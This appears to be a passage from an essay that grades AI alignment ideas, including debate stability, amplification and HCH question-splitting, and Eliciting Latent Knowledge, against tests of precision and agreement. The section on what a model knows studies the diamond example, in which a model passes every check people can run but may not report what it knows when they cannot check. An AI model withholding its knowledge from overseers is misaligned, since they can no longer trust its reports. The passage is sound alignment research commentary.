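People already seem to apply stability in different ways. Guan and Hou define it much as the theorists do, but in their experiment they implemented it by checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote. This makes the checks more reliable but doesn't make the argument more stable. A reader of the first version of the theory thought stability ruled out any argument that needs every step to be correct, whereas in the July 2026 version, stability is a matter of degree.

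#### Splitting up problems

Barnes and Christiano's withdrawal also covers amplification. They explained that a question may split into subquestions that the model can't answer, and that people can't always tell this from a good split without going through the whole tree of subquestions. They planned a separate post on this, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it. The verdict is "partly" because they gave up only the hope of trusting arbitrarily large trees, not the broader idea that people can split up most hard thinking.

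The broader idea rules out very little. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a "substantial proportion" of what a model knows can be supported by a long argument whose individual steps people can understand. A defender could accept any number of counterexamples and still hold this view. Critics and defenders have since distinguished several more definite claims about splitting, but they have not agreed on an experiment that would refute any of them.

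The equation for HCH is precise, but it doesn't fully capture the intended idea of a person's considered judgement, because the people in the tree could satisfy it by running a program they don't understand. The concept helped critics such as Wentworth say which problems they think a group can't split. But they used it mainly to argue against amplification, so it gets only partial credit.

Nobody seems to have asked several people to predict independently which tasks a group could split up, so there is no evidence on whether they would agree. Shah did predict that Ought's relay would be very slow on one of the harder puzzles, but a test of agreement would need predictions from several people about many different tasks, made before anyone attempted them.

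#### What a model knows

There is no clear record of anyone withdrawing a belief about what a model knows. Christiano moved from trying to define a well-informed overseer to asking how to train a model to report its knowledge. He may have changed his mind, or just found a better question.

The diamond example still rules out the important mistake of assuming that if a model correctly answers every question people can check, it will also report what it knows when they can't check. But the concept behind the example fails the test of precision, because researchers still can't define "know" for cases where people don't already agree.

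People can use this question without accepting amplification, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats amplification as one of many solutions that might fail. In a discussion with Christiano, Alfour used the question to point out that some of a model's thinking may happen in its tools. This deserves only partial credit because he was discussing Christiano's research, and there is no clear example of anyone using the concept in unrelated work.

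Nobody seems to have tested whether people given new cases agree on what a model knows. Agreement that the predictor knows about a theft would prove little, because the example was designed to be clear. Researchers would learn more by asking about a diamond that a thief has replaced with a perfect synthetic copy, or about a plan that a model worked out partly on paper.
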